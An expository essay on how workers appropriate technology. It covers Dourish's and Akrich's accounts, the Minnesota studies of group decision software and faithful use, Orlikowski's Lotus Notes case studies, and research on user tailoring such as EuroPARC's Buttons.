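# How workers appropriate technology: tailoring, negotiating and going beyond what designers intended

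## What appropriation means and where the idea came from

Appropriation is the process by which people take up a technology, adapt it and fit it into the way they work, sometimes for purposes its makers never intended. The word is a technical term in both computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), which studies how people work together with computers and designs systems for them, and the study of information systems in organisations. Salovaara (2008), in *Inventing New Uses for Tools*, traces interest in appropriation to the late 1980s, when researchers began to see that a system's design does not determine how people will use it, or what for.

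Dourish's *The Appropriation of Interactive Technologies* (2003) gives a small example of appropriation, involving the filing scheme of an engineering organisation working on a bridge. The project was at an early stage, and the engineers dealt less with the bridge itself than with reports, letters, petitions, permits, drawings, maps and newspaper articles about it. The organisation had an official set of categories for these documents, called the Uniform File System. Three of Dourish's colleagues at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), Jeanette Blomberg, Lucy Suchman and Randy Trigg, interviewed the engineers about their filing.

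One engineer talked through which category to file a document under. Floodplain Evaluations was a possibility. Drainage normally belonged to the design phase, which the project had not reached. Draft Environmental Document was "pretty vague", and the engineer added, "So I'll never find it." The engineer chose Drainage, "even though that's not where it belongs". Groups departed from the filing scheme more openly, writing on printed copies in the workspace how they had amended the categories or agreed to apply them.

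Dourish attributes the trouble to classification itself, since no set of categories is ever complete, rather than to a flaw in this scheme, which the organisation had made for exactly this kind of work. The local fixes had a drawback, though, because project files move with a project from phase to phase. Someone who needs the document years later may be in another building and not know why it was filed under Drainage.

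Dourish defines appropriation as "the way in which technologies are adopted, adapted and incorporated into working practice". It includes customisation, in which users explicitly reconfigure a system to suit local needs, such as by changing its settings. But people can also put a system to a new purpose, or develop habits around it, without changing any settings. Drainage came to mean something to the engineer that it did not mean on the official list, although nobody had reconfigured anything. Dourish thinks this kind of change goes deeper than customisation, because the technology becomes part of what a group understands in common. Colleagues can then read things into a folder or a calendar entry that the software does not represent.

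Appropriation overlaps with adoption, tailoring and workarounds, and the bridge project has an example of each. Adoption means taking up a technology. The organisation required the Uniform File System and the engineers filed by it, so a survey of adoption would record a success but miss how they used it. In *Towards an Appropriation Infrastructure*, Pipek, Stevens and colleagues (2008) make a similar criticism of research on the diffusion of innovations, which they think treats a technology as a fixed thing that an outsider brings into a foreign social system. Tailoring means changing the system itself once it is in use, as some groups did when they wrote amendments onto the printed scheme. A workaround gets past an obstacle without removing it, as when the engineer chose Drainage and left the scheme unchanged.

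Appropriation can also happen without tailoring or workarounds. Dourish retells a study of a British building society (a mortgage lender) whose staff followed a formal process that specified which facts to gather about an applicant. The staff saw their job as building a case for the loan, so it mattered to them whether a salary figure came from the employer or the applicant. The process required the figure but had no place to record how it was obtained, so they walked from desk to desk and made telephone calls to find out. They skipped none of the steps, but they needed these visits and calls to make the process work in their office.

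### What designers intend

We can only say that people depart from a design if we know what the design assumed. For appropriation, designers' intentions are the users, tasks and ways of working that a technology's makers took for granted and built into it, whether or not anyone wrote them down. The sociologist Madeleine Akrich developed this idea in a chapter of Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992). She argues that designers cannot avoid forming hypotheses about the world their product will enter, including the skills, tastes and motives of the people there. They "inscribe" this picture in the technical content of the object, and Akrich calls the result a script. Some scripts are easy to read, such as that of an Angolan hoe with two handles, made for women who carry children on their backs.

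Her main example is a solar lighting kit with a panel, a battery and a lamp. It came out of a French government agency's efforts to promote new energy sources, meet a need for lighting in poorer countries and help the French photoelectric industry find a market. Akrich followed the kit to Africa. The wires came in fixed lengths with non-standard plugs, so people could not easily fit the kit to rooms of different sizes. The batteries were watertight, and outside the capital no shop stocked them or the right fluorescent tubes. The only switch was on the lamp, normally out of reach. The contractor who installed the kits forbade owners to call in a local electrician and offered to visit twice a year instead.

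The designers had a reason for each of these choices. Longer wires would have reduced performance. Non-standard plugs and sealed batteries kept people from tampering. Direct current was cheaper, but local electricians knew only alternating current and might connect the panel the wrong way round. The designers wanted a kit that could not fail, and the one they made, Akrich writes, "would tolerate only a docile user". They had to satisfy the donor agency and the government receiving the gift. The people who would use the lamp had no part in the negotiation.

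Nobody had set out to exclude anyone. Intentions in Akrich's sense can therefore include ones that no designer would recognise as a wish, which makes them hard for researchers to establish by asking. Akrich could not identify them by examining the object either. The plugs had not seemed important to her before she left Paris, and she noticed them because of the clash between the user the designers had imagined and the people who had the kit in their homes.

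Generators in rural Senegal left their users much more room to decide how to use them. The administration gave small ones to village youth groups, who lent them to members and rented them to other villagers. Each generator stood on a trailer, so it could be taken to whoever wanted it. Its fuel tank separated the cost of running it from the cost of buying it, so the borrower could pay for the fuel and oil. Akrich argues that this kind of rental depends on such features. A solar panel provides no comparable measure of what a night's use costs.

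### Why a design does not settle use

Akrich explains what makers put into an object. At Xerox in the early 1980s, Suchman, one of the researchers who interviewed the bridge engineers, had studied why people so regularly do something else with it. The company had launched a large photocopier with an advertisement in which a figure in a white lab coat assured customers that they need only press the green button, but customers said the machine was too complicated. Suchman had a copier installed at PARC and videotaped her co-workers trying to use it. They were scientists and engineers, and they had trouble too. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), she attributes the trouble to unfamiliarity with this particular machine. She argues that making sense of any new artefact is hard, and that users would still have to do that work however much the interface or instructions improved.

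Meanwhile, other researchers at PARC were building a help system for the copier. They relied on a theory then common in artificial intelligence, that people act by carrying out plans and a machine can help by working from a representation of the plan. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) argued that this theory misunderstands how plans relate to action. She borrowed a contrast between two navigators. The European charts a course and relates every move to it. The navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets off towards an island and steers by the wind, waves, current and stars. He can point to his destination at any moment but cannot describe his course. Suchman argued that all purposeful action, including the European's, is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's. She called it situated action, in which people respond as they go to one another and to circumstances that nobody could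 have listed beforehand.

On this view, plans still matter as things people use. They are vague in advance because they have to cover the unforeseen, and afterwards they make what happened look tidier than it was. Suchman compares a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will see it. A procedure, a manual or a piece of software can likewise leave out details that its users will see for themselves. In *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (1983), a study of an accounting office, she had already objected that system designers recognise how central procedures are to office work but tend to ignore the work of carrying them out.

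Suchman argues that designers cannot fully specify how people are to use a machine. She draws on an exercise in which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel asked his students to write down a short conversation and, next to each remark, what the speakers had understood by it. Garfinkel kept asking for more precision, and the students eventually gave up and told him that the task was impossible, because each explanation had added something new to explain. If a few lines of talk between friends cannot be fully explained, neither can the use of a machine.

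Suchman's direct evidence is narrower than her conclusion. The tapes show people following instructions on an unfamiliar machine, and she says the study is best read as one of instructed action, not of copying in ordinary work. Dourish extended the argument to everyday use. He argued that people at work draw on whatever the setting offers, including technologies, so they rework those technologies as they go. Because colleagues share their practices, the reworking becomes shared too. That would make appropriation a normal part of working together. The lighting kit suggests a limit to this argument, since its owners were presumably as good at improvising as anyone else but had very little in the kit to improvise with.

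### Marx, the household and the street mechanic

Pipek and colleagues trace the term "appropriation" to Hegel and Marx through the founders of adaptive structuration theory, which explains how groups take up the rules built into a technology. Marx argued that production creates needs as well as goods, and that people's needs grow as they make the products their own. He tied this process to the distribution of work, wealth and power.

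Research on media in the home also used the term. In 1992, Roger Silverstone and his colleagues described how households "domesticate" television sets and other media, as people once tamed wild animals. They used "appropriation" for the early stage, when a household acquires an object and brings it home. CSCW researchers use the word for something closer to a later stage, which Silverstone called incorporation, when the household fits the object into its daily routines.

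Ron Eglash brought power into the discussion of appropriation. He observes that most people think of technology as the product of elite groups, and in *Appropriating Technology* he looks at how people far from those groups make it their own. He ranks the cases by how much people change the technology. In *reinterpretation*, they change only its meaning. A graffiti tag, for example, lays claim to a building without altering its structure or function. In *adaptation*, they also change its use. Companies sold cassette players to Egypt's Bedouin minority for listening to the majority's music, but the Bedouin used the record button to tape their own songs, which eventually produced a Bedouin pop star. In *reinvention*, people change the structure as well. Latino mechanics in the United States connected car shock absorbers to electrically controlled air pumps, so that a part meant to damp movement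 made the car bounce.

Eglash's ranking measures how far lay people have moved from consuming technology towards producing it. He insists that it does not measure success or virtue, since neo-Nazi groups are also outsiders who adapt technology to gain power. Manufacturers can prevent such adaptation, and he accuses corporations of designing rigid products because forcing customers into a limited range of behaviour is profitable. Workers are in a similar position when others choose their software, though Eglash's cases come mostly from outside the workplace, and employees who depart from a design have to contend with their employer as well as the manufacturer.

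### Two senses of the word

Dourish defines appropriation broadly, as any fitting of a technology into practice. This includes what the building society's staff did, although they broke none of the rules of their process. Salovaara quotes this definition but works with a narrower one, "the invention of new purposes of use". Eglash's concept of adaptation is similarly narrow because it requires people to violate a technology's intended purpose. In this narrower sense, only use beyond or against the design counts as appropriation.

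The broad and narrow senses of appropriation support different claims. Dourish is right almost by definition in the broad sense when he calls appropriation endemic to collaborative work, but it doesn't follow that most workers constantly invent uses that nobody foresaw. Claims in the narrow sense are riskier because they require establishing what the technology was for, which can be hard. In the case of the Bedouin cassette players, the designers deliberately included a recording function, but the marketing mentioned only playback. Whether taping one's own songs went against the intended purpose depends on whose intention one takes, and Eglash counts the assumptions of marketers and the public as well as those of designers.

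The narrow sense also carries praise or blame, which the broad sense mostly lacks. The person who found a new use can see it as ingenuity, while a safety officer sees misuse. Salovaara tries to stay neutral but concedes that taking the user's side puts him on the "sunny" side of the subject. It is best to keep "appropriation" on its own for the broad sense and to spell out the narrow one as use beyond or against the design.

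## How people's use gives a technology its rules

The bridge engineer who chose Drainage was following a rule of sorts that was not on the official list. Information systems research offers two main accounts of where such rules come from. In *Capturing the Complexity in Advanced Technology Use* (1994), Gerardine DeSanctis and Marshall Scott Poole argued that designers build rules into a technology and that groups then use them in their own ways, sometimes against the designers' wishes. In *Using Technology and Constituting Structures* (2000), Wanda Orlikowski replied that a technology contains no rules until people make them by using it repeatedly.

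Both accounts draw on the British sociologist Anthony Giddens, who used "structure" to mean the rules and resources that people rely on when they act. For example, speakers need grammar to make sentences, and grammar lasts only because they keep using it. Giddens thought the rules of an office or a profession worked similarly, so that structure shapes what people do and exists only in their actions. His theory does not explicitly deal with technology, so the researchers who borrowed it had to decide whether software could contain structure.

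### Features and spirit

DeSanctis, who worked on information systems, and Poole, who studied group communication, met at the University of Minnesota in 1986. Universities were then building group decision support systems, software that helps people in a meeting list ideas, rate them and vote. The designers hoped for better decisions, but early trials gave uneven results. Poole had already found something similar in meetings without computers, where groups with the same resources, trying to follow the same technique, made decisions in different ways. They called their joint explanation adaptive structuration theory.

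DeSanctis and Poole distinguished a technology's features from its spirit. Features are particular functions, such as entering ideas anonymously. Spirit is the general intent and values that the technology's design and the way it is introduced convey. *The Minnesota GDSS Research Project* (DeSanctis, Poole and colleagues, 2008) reviews two decades of this work and describes the team's system, Software Aided Meeting Management (SAMM). The team designed SAMM around values including rational discussion, shared leadership and open but constructive conflict. To check that these came across, researchers asked novices to describe the system, and the descriptions matched the intended spirit to a good degree.

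A technology's spirit helps people decide what its features leave open. A voting function doesn't specify whether to talk first or what to do about a narrow result. A group that thinks SAMM is for careful discussion may treat a close vote as a reason to keep talking, while one that thinks it is for saving time will count the votes and go on to the next item. Spirit can be unclear, for instance when the design team changes during development or when the people who introduce a system misunderstand it.

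Groups also bring rules from the task, the organisation and their past meetings, and members work out in conversation how to combine these with what the software offers. The Minnesota team broke this conversation into *appropriation moves*, single remarks or actions by which a member takes up, explains, alters or rejects a feature. Their coding scheme, based on the figures of speech studied in rhetoric, has 37 types of move in nine categories. One category covers comparing the system to something else. Members of some quality-improvement teams, for example, called the software a "secretary" and a "coach". The secretary comparison led some of them to expect artificial intelligence, and they rejected the system when it made no suggestions.

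### One group, two meetings

A hypothetical department of seven people has money for one new project. Each person can type proposals anonymously on their own keyboard, and the list appears on a shared screen. They can then vote, and the screen shows the totals once everyone has finished.

At the first meeting, a member suggests that everyone type in proposals before anyone speaks. In the coding scheme, this is a bid for the group to use a feature, and the others affirm it by starting to type. Someone asks whether the vote will be final, and a colleague answers that it is only meant to find out where they disagree. This answer counts as a constraint, because it narrows what the vote can mean to the group. The vote splits four to three, the members spend half an hour discussing why, and two of them change their minds. This is a faithful appropriation, because the group used the features in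 line with the spirit of open discussion.

A month later the manager opens the meeting by naming the project she prefers. She types it in as the first entry and asks everyone to vote on it, so that the director can see the team is behind her. Nobody enters an alternative, and the vote is seven to nil. A computer log would show much the same features in use as before, but the team has used a tool for collecting independent opinions to endorse the manager's choice. DeSanctis and colleagues call such unfaithful use *ironic*. One of their examples is a member defining the voting procedure as a way to determine who agrees with the leader.

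The theory treats a group's consensus on how to use a system separately from faithfulness, because a group can agree on an unfaithful use, as everyone in the second meeting may, or quarrel over a faithful one. The next time the manager calls a vote, the members will know what she expects, and a rule that voting means confirming will shape what they do. If one of them proposes listing ideas first and the others ignore the proposal, the scheme counts their silence as an indirect rejection. The theory follows Giddens closely here, because the group has produced a rule by acting on it.

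Unfaithful use can be as good as faithful use. DeSanctis and colleagues regard many unfaithful uses as creative applications that the designers had not thought of. They object to uses that undermine the system's values, such as taking a vote to impose the majority's will or letting the group's expert steer the outcome.

### What the software changed in the laboratory

The team ran its experiments with groups of three to seven people in a room with a terminal for each member and a large shared display. In one task, which the team used repeatedly, each group divided a sum of money among six projects that stood for different values, so there was no right answer and much room for disagreement. The researchers measured how far the members' preferences converged between the start and the end. To separate the effect of the computer from the effect of having any procedure, they compared groups that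 had the software, groups that carried out the same procedures by hand, and groups that had only the task.

Much of the effect came from the procedures. Groups that followed them, with or without the computer, converged more than groups that had only the task. The software worked better than the manual version when members disagreed strongly at the start, but not when they already mostly agreed. It also helped groups find better solutions to complex problems with a checkable answer and produce more ideas on open-ended tasks.

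But groups with the software also spent a large share of their time discussing how to use it, and they had more open conflict. The researchers think the displayed ratings probably caused the conflict by showing people where they differed. In two laboratory studies, members with the software were less satisfied with the process, and thought less of their decisions, than members who worked by hand. In another study, eight student groups had the system for eight meetings on a class project. Three groups adopted it enthusiastically, four cut their use sharply after the third or fourth meeting, and one rejected it from the start.

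The experimenters chose to let groups use the software as they saw fit, so groups with identical software used it differently. Some used it to open up discussion, dealt with conflict constructively and adapted it to the task. These groups could equal or surpass the effective groups without software on consensus, perceived quality and satisfaction. Groups that let the software determine how the meeting ran, or used it mechanically, did worse. This supports the claim that results depend on appropriation, but the researchers did not assign groups to particular ways of using the software, so the better results may come from groups that already argued well and would have used any software well.

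The team varied how much choice the software gave group members. Some versions let them decide how to apply the functions, while more restrictive versions made them follow a set course. The restrictive versions led to more faithful use and more talk about the substance of the decision, while groups with freer versions talked more about how to organise themselves. The team also compared simple tools for listing and voting with more advanced ones, such as a procedure for analysing who has a stake in a plan. On average, groups with the advanced tools used them more faithfully, argued less over how to use them and analysed their options more thoroughly.

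In a study of facilitators, who guide groups through meetings, groups did better when the facilitator left members some control than when the facilitator made them use the system as instructed. When the features were complex, both kinds of facilitation were better than none.

Miller (2008), in *Facilitator Effects On The Process Of GSS Appropriation*, examined facilitators more closely, using videotapes of 48 groups of undergraduates from an earlier experiment. In half the groups the facilitator directed the use of the software, and in the other half the members decided whether and how to use it. The amount of direction affected the number and types of appropriation moves. So did which facilitator a group had, even among groups meant to receive the same treatment. There were only two facilitators, and one of them had designed the original experiment, so we cannot say what about them made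 the difference. Still, a group's idea of what a technology is for seems to come partly from whoever introduces it.

### How to measure faithfulness

The Minnesota researchers scored faithfulness with a checklist. For each stage of a meeting, they listed the actions that would carry out SAMM's intended procedure. When evaluating alternatives, for example, a group should enter its solutions, discuss them, use the tool to rate, rank or vote on them, wait until everyone has finished before looking at the totals, and then discuss the result. Coders counted the correct actions in transcripts of the videotapes and divided that count by the number of actions the group should have taken, which gave a score from 0.0 to 1.0.

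More faithful groups converged more. DeSanctis and colleagues report that faithfulness helped to the extent that it encouraged the kind of discussion the task required. The evidence was mixed on whether members of more faithful groups were more satisfied, more confident, or thought their decisions were better. Overall, how a group appropriated the software had modest direct effects on the outcome, while the discussion itself had strong effects.

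This kind of checklist is better at detecting missing steps than a changed purpose. The group in the rubber-stamp meeting skipped only the two discussions. It entered a solution, voted on it with the tool and waited for all the votes, so it would earn at least half the points for that stage. The researchers had a separate scheme that fits this case better. Coders recorded whether a group was using the software for the task, for running the meeting, for power or for other ends.

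In *Advancing the Theory of Adaptive Structuration* (1997), Chin, Gopal and Salisbury developed a five-item questionnaire that measures how faithfully people *believe* they have used a system. They ran three experiments with an electronic meeting system, two to select the items and one to confirm them. In the final experiment, they tested statistically whether the items were consistent with one another, measured something distinct from similar concepts, and related to other measures as the theory predicts.

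The questionnaire takes much less work than coding hours of videotape, and researchers can use it wherever people are willing to fill it in. But unlike the coding, it measures whether people's use matches their own idea of the system, which may have come from their manager. Members of the rubber-stamp group might honestly report that they had used the voting tool properly, since they voted as their manager asked and the tool worked.

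The checklist works only if somebody knows the correct steps. The Minnesota team could list them because they had designed SAMM and written down its values. Akrich had no such list for the solar lamp. Commercial software may have several versions of the correct steps when a vendor designs it, a consultant configures it and a manager introduces it.

### Meetings at the tax office and the oil company

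From the third year the team also took SAMM to two workplaces. At the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, they followed ten teams of five to ten people working on quality problems. The teams met in a room with the software and could choose whether to use it. At the oil company Texaco, they spent eight months following three teams, which ranged from fourteen senior managers to seven junior staff designing an automated night-time procedure for databases. A later Texaco study covered 47 teams.

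Quiet and low-ranking members participated more in the workplace meetings, which had not happened in the laboratory. The researchers attribute the difference to how they measured participation. In the laboratory they counted every remark equally, but in the field they noted particular times when someone spoke up. Teams using the software did not produce more ideas than teams using a flipchart or paper, partly because workplace brainstorming was also a ritual to show that the team was being creative.

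New teams used the SAMM software more, and better, than established teams, which tended to carry their existing conflicts into how they used it. DeSanctis and colleagues concluded that introducing such a system is unlikely to repair a troubled group without other help, such as strong facilitation. About half of the groups that used SAMM for several sessions succeeded with it.

In the study of 47 teams, the researchers surveyed members three times over a year and a half about a range of communication tools. In technical teams, using the technology to dominate others was associated with poorer coordination at both the second and third surveys. Creative adaptation of the technology was associated with poorer coordination at the second survey but better coordination at the third. The researchers suggest that adapting a tool is a burden until people are used to it. None of the measures predicted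 how effective the teams thought they were.

The Minnesota programme's great strength was that it used one system, one theory and many of the same tasks for years, so its results build on one another. DeSanctis and colleagues acknowledge that, for the same reason, some results may apply only to SAMM, but they point out that studies of other meeting systems agree on several points. SAMM also had little success outside research. Schmitz, Teng and Webb, in *Capturing the Complexity of Malleable IT Use*, have since extended the theory from groups to individuals who adapt flexible software to their tasks.

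### Enactment

Orlikowski accepted that people shape technology by using it, but she objected to the starting point of adaptive structuration theory, which locates rules and resources in the technology and then asks how people take them up. She argued that this contradicts Giddens, for whom structure exists only in action. Designers can build a voting procedure into software, but it structures nobody's behaviour until people regularly use it. In *Technologies-in-Practice* (1999), an earlier version of the paper, Orlikowski writes that designers can build features into technologies but not structures.

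Orlikowski also objected to treating a technology as finished when it leaves its makers. People add data, install extensions and change settings, so there may be no stable set of built-in rules to compare their use with. She counted her own 1992 work among the studies that made these mistakes.

She proposed *enactment* in place of appropriation. By using a technology repeatedly, people create a set of rules and resources that guides how they use it next time. She called this set a technology-in-practice, to distinguish it from the object itself. The anthropologist Jean Lave had made a similar distinction about supermarkets. The building and its shelves are the same for everyone, but each shopper has a personal version of the shop, which may leave out some aisles.

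Orlikowski argues that when people use a technology, they draw on the equipment and its functions, on norms about how to behave at work, and on their understanding of what the technology is for. Their use then tends to reinforce all of these. Someone who thinks a program is useless will open it rarely, get little from it and go on thinking it useless.

The two theories are closer than this makes them appear. DeSanctis and colleagues also write that structures have no reality apart from the practices they belong to, and that a voting feature does not, for practical purposes, exist for a group that never considers it. So both sides can agree that an unused button is not a rule. They still differ over whether research should begin with the technology and judge use against it, or begin with what people habitually do. Orlikowski rejected "appropriation" only in the sense of taking up rules that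 are already in the object. Enactment is still a theory of how appropriation happens in Dourish's broad sense of fitting a technology into working practice.

### One product, three companies

Orlikowski's evidence came from Lotus Notes, a groupware program (software for a group to use together) that went on sale in 1989. It combined electronic mail, shared discussion databases and tools that let users build their own applications.

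The designers of Notes were five developers at a small company called Iris Associates. As a student, its founder, Ray Ozzie, had been impressed to see people with no knowledge of computers collaborate through a shared system. The developers believed in decentralised control and made it possible to create applications in every copy of Notes, although Ozzie admitted this was a nightmare for the people who had to manage it. The developers were also the first to use Notes, which helped them design Notes itself, and their habit of collaborating through it strengthened their belief in software for collaboration.

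The second company, which Orlikowski calls Alpha, was a multinational consulting firm. Its chief information officer hoped that Notes would stop consultants in different offices from solving the same problems separately. He bought thousands of copies and had them installed quickly. About forty technical staff took to Notes and swapped solutions in the discussion databases, and some designed their own databases.

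Most of the consultants Orlikowski studied barely used Notes. She shadowed half a dozen managers and partners for a few days after their training, and found that they used it for an average of two minutes a day, usually to check for mail. She gives three reasons. Some doubted that software had much to do with managing client relationships, and the training, which covered the mechanics of the program, did not change their minds. Others would have had to learn it in hours they could not bill to a client, and people below partner level took care to avoid such hours. Finally, Alpha promoted people or pushed them out, so consultants guarded the expertise that set them apart. "People hide information because it gives them an edge," one manager told her.

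A smaller set of consultants used Notes regularly to send memos, transfer files and read news. It sped up their existing tasks, and they hoped this would give them an advantage over their colleagues, even though the program was meant for sharing knowledge.

Zeta, the third company, made marketing-analysis software. Its fifty customer support specialists began using Notes in 1992, through an application their department had built in it called the Incident Tracking Support System. They recorded each customer's problem and the steps they took to solve it. The database grew from about 4,000 entries in December 1992 to 35,000 two years later, by which time specialists said they could resolve up to half of new problems just by searching it. Managers had changed how they assessed staff to give credit for keeping good records and reusing existing solutions.

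The specialists also went beyond this intended use. They were supposed to record each call in Notes as it happened, but many found it hard to type and listen at once, so they made notes on paper and entered them after the call. They browsed one another's cases to learn from them. When they saw an open case they recognised, they began to add unsolicited advice, whereas before Notes they had helped only when a colleague asked. Senior specialists extracted sample problems into a separate database to train new recruits. Managers allowed variations on the recommended procedure if they gave good results.

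Orlikowski concludes that the different uses came from people's different circumstances, interests and understandings, not from the product. The evidence from Alpha supports this best, because the technical staff and the consultants had the same program from the same employer, but only the consultants were under pressure over billing and promotion. The comparison is still imperfect, since the technical staff also knew more about computers and worked on problems that Notes suited.

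Zeta's staff were a small, cooperative department of software experts with thorough training and an application designed for their task, while Alpha's consultants had a general program and a poor introduction to it. The two companies were therefore not using quite the same product, and it is impossible to tell how much of the difference in use came from incentives and how much from the application. Orlikowski draws only limited generalisations. She expects collaborative use of such a program in small, collegial and technically fluent groups, but not in large, competitive ones with little interest in technology.

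In the 1999 paper, Orlikowski also compares each group's use with what Iris had wanted. She finds that the technical staff and the Zeta specialists came close to the designers' vision of collaboration, and that the consultants did not. This is very like a judgement of faithfulness, but she uses it differently from DeSanctis and Poole, explaining the match by how well people's existing practices suited the designers' intentions. To make the comparison, she still had to describe what the designers intended and what functions they had provided.

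### Does the technology contain any structure?

Markus and Silver (2008), in *A Foundation for the Study of IT Effects*, defend this part of DeSanctis and Poole's work. They observe that researchers widely adopted the concept of appropriation but neglected spirit and structural features, possibly because critics had found these two concepts inconsistent with Giddens. Yet anyone who wants to show that a technology contributes to an outcome needs a way to describe the technology. Markus and Silver propose replacing the two concepts with three.

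*Technical objects* are the system and its parts. *Functional affordances* are what a given kind of user could do with them to reach a goal. *Symbolic expressions* are what such users could take the objects to mean. In the imaginary department, the technical objects include the keyboards, the unsigned entries and the vote counter. One functional affordance is that a junior member can propose a project without being identified. She may take the displayed totals to mean that every opinion counts equally or, if she has sat through the second meeting, that the management is counting heads.

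This revision distinguishes what the designers wanted, what the people introducing the system told the group, and what the members understood, all of which "spirit" had combined. It also answers the criticism that rules are being placed inside objects, because an affordance is a possibility for someone and becomes a rule only through use. *Technology Affordances and Constraints in Management Information Systems (MIS)* (Majchrzak and Markus, 2012) likewise explains the effects of information systems by the relationship between people and features. However, researchers lose a single standard of faithful use and must say what the system makes possible for each kind of user.

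Another worry is that enactment understates what software forbids. Orlikowski accepts that software limits its users. Tax software, for example, lets them fill in an official form but not invent another. She expects people to have less freedom with machinery than with software, and less with software tied into a larger system, so an air traffic controller has less room to improvise than someone with a home computer. Such limits hardly appear in the Notes cases, though. Billing rules, rivals and their own doubts held the consultants back, and Notes was an unusually open product whose designers wanted users to change it.

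If she had studied a more closed system, such as the solar lamp, her explanation would have had to give the technology a larger part. In the imaginary meeting, if the software keeps ballots secret, the manager can make the vote a test of loyalty, but she cannot see on the screen who voted against her and would have to ask for a show of hands. An enactment theorist can correctly reply that people also decide how to respond to a limit, as the manager would by asking. But they have to deal with the limit whether or not they have made it part of their routine.

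Critics have raised a similar worry about both theories. In *Sociomateriality & Institutional Logics*, Seidel and Berente (2013) group DeSanctis and Poole with Orlikowski as researchers who focus on human agency, in contrast to those who treat technology as an outside cause. They describe sociomateriality, a later approach that treats people and technology as intertwined in practice, as a response to the shortcomings of both camps. Orlikowski also adopted this approach.

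The two theories disagree partly because they rest on different comparisons. The Minnesota experimenters varied the software and gave it to temporary groups with no careers at stake, so they were well placed to see the effects of its features. Orlikowski followed one product through organisations with different rewards and habits, so she was well placed to see how those affected its use.

Adaptive structuration theory is the better explanation when the technology varies or when its purpose is clear. It explains why a restrictive version of SAMM led to more faithful use than a freer one, and why a rubber-stamp vote counts as a failure when the system was built for open discussion, even if everyone is content. An account based only on the group's habits would describe that vote accurately but give no particular reason to call it a failure.

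Enactment explains the Alpha consultants better than adaptive structuration theory does. Adaptive structuration theory can include a firm's promotion system among the "other sources of structure", but its main measurements concern how people use features, and the consultants hardly used them. Enactment also explains Zeta better. A specialist who wrote notes on paper was departing from the procedure that managers had designed into the tracking application, but was still being faithful to Notes, because Iris had wanted users to have independence over their work. When the makers of a technology intend its users to decide what it is for, almost any use counts as faithful, so the explanation has to come from the users' work.

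## How workers tailor software and pass the changes on

The support specialists at Zeta used Notes through an application that their own department had built. Researchers can follow this kind of tailoring more easily than other forms of appropriation because it leaves files behind. In *Patterns of Sharing Customizable Software* (1990), Mackay compared following such files through an organisation to tracing archaeological finds through a population.

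Kahler (2001), in *Supporting Collaborative Tailoring*, reports that Randy Trigg, one of the researchers who interviewed the bridge engineers, thought software should be tailorable because one product has to serve many customers whose tasks and habits differ and whose work keeps changing after they buy it. Some customers are also unsure how they work. Trigg described a worker who, when asked about her own job, could not say whether it made sense to archive certain documents.

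### From choosing an option to changing the program

According to Kahler's summary, Austin Henderson and Morten Kyng distinguished three levels of tailoring. People can choose among behaviours that the designers anticipated, build new behaviours from existing pieces, or alter the software itself. Anders Mørch distinguished similar levels, called customisation, integration and extension. Integration includes attaching a ready-made component to a program and linking functions with a macro, a stored series of commands that runs as one. The two schemes are similar enough that the names choosing, combining and altering fit both.

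A clerk at a housing association might write every Friday to tenants whose rent is late. She first tailors her word processor by choosing settings that open new documents with the association's letterhead and put the print command within easy reach. She needs to know that these settings exist and what their names mean. If she picks the wrong one, she sees it at once and can change it back.

Next she combines commands and programs. She records a macro that opens the letter, inserts the date, prints two copies and saves the file. She also links the letter to the spreadsheet where a colleague keeps the rent records, so that names and sums are filled in automatically. To do this, she has to break her routine into steps, work out what stays the same from week to week, and understand how one program passes data to the other. If the colleague inserts a column in the spreadsheet, the letters may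 show the wrong sum without any visible sign of a problem on her screen.

Some tenants have agreed to pay off their debt in instalments and should not get the letter. Neither program can check for that, so she has to alter the software by writing code that compares each tenant's payments with the agreement. She also needs to anticipate cases such as a payment delayed by a bank holiday and test the code on them, because a mistake could send a threatening letter to someone who has paid.

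Each level also requires something different from the software. In the workshop report *Tailorable Groupware*, Mørch, Stiemerlieng and Wulf (1998) explain that choosing requires help picking compatible options, combining requires an architecture that new parts can fit into, and altering requires an editor and a stock of mechanisms to work with. Most tailorable systems of the time allowed changes only to the user interface. The workshop's participants agreed, based on studies by two of them, that deeper tailoring is often a barrier for ordinary users. One participant, who had built a system for displaying data, found that psychological barriers kept many people from using its advanced tailoring functions, even though the functions seemed useful.

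The line between using software and tailoring it is not always clear. Henderson and Kyng proposed that people tailor when they change the stable aspects of a tool, but they admitted that changing the font of a document could count as either. A clerk who changes the font in one letter is using the word processor, but if she changes it in the template for all her letters, she is probably tailoring the program.

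### Buttons

At EuroPARC, Xerox's laboratory in Cambridge, Allan MacLean and colleagues tried to make it easier to move from one level of tailoring to the next. Dourish (1999), in *Evolution in the Adoption and Use of Collaborative Technologies*, describes their system, called Buttons. Each button was an object on the screen that held code in the programming language Lisp and ran it when pressed. People could keep buttons on the desktop, put them in documents or email them to others, much as workers now share agent skills (stored instructions for AI systems).

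In the early versions, a button held only its Lisp code, so people had to be able to read Lisp to change one. Later versions let people alter a button's appearance and set its parameters separately from the rest of the code. For example, a button that printed a document could have the printer's name as a parameter, so a colleague on another floor would only have to type in a different name. Heavy users had as many as fifty buttons on their screens.

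MacLean and colleagues counted nine ways of tailoring a button and claimed that these formed a series of small steps, from changes that needed little or no programming to writing new buttons. They called this series a "tailorability mountain". In practice, people often skipped the early steps. Kahler reports that they did much of their tailoring by "begging, stealing or borrowing" a suitable button and then adding or changing something.

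At first, users found the buttons unfamiliar and thought they cluttered the screen. After using, swapping and adapting them for a while, they came to regard the buttons as personal. The researchers had to work to bring this about, and they called what they were trying to establish a "tailoring culture". One part of it was a rule that a button sent to you by a colleague became "your button", which you were free to change. Parameters made a button easy to change, but without that rule, Dourish explains, the recipient might have treated it as the sender's property and left it alone.

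Kathleen Carter and Henderson concluded from Buttons that tailorability is "a relationship to rather than a property of technology". Their evidence comes from one group of users, with whom the researchers worked closely on both the software and the culture. We therefore can't tell how much tailoring the software alone would have produced, or whether tailoring would become a habit in an office where no researcher encouraged it.

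### Who tailors, and what sets them off

Mackay studied people who had no such encouragement, the staff of Project Athena, who used its campus-wide network of workstations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Over four months she interviewed 51 of them, from secretaries to systems programmers, and collected their preference files. They could change menus, fonts, keys, the layout of windows and much else. She counted only lasting changes that people could make without writing code, so her results mostly concern choosing and some simple combining.

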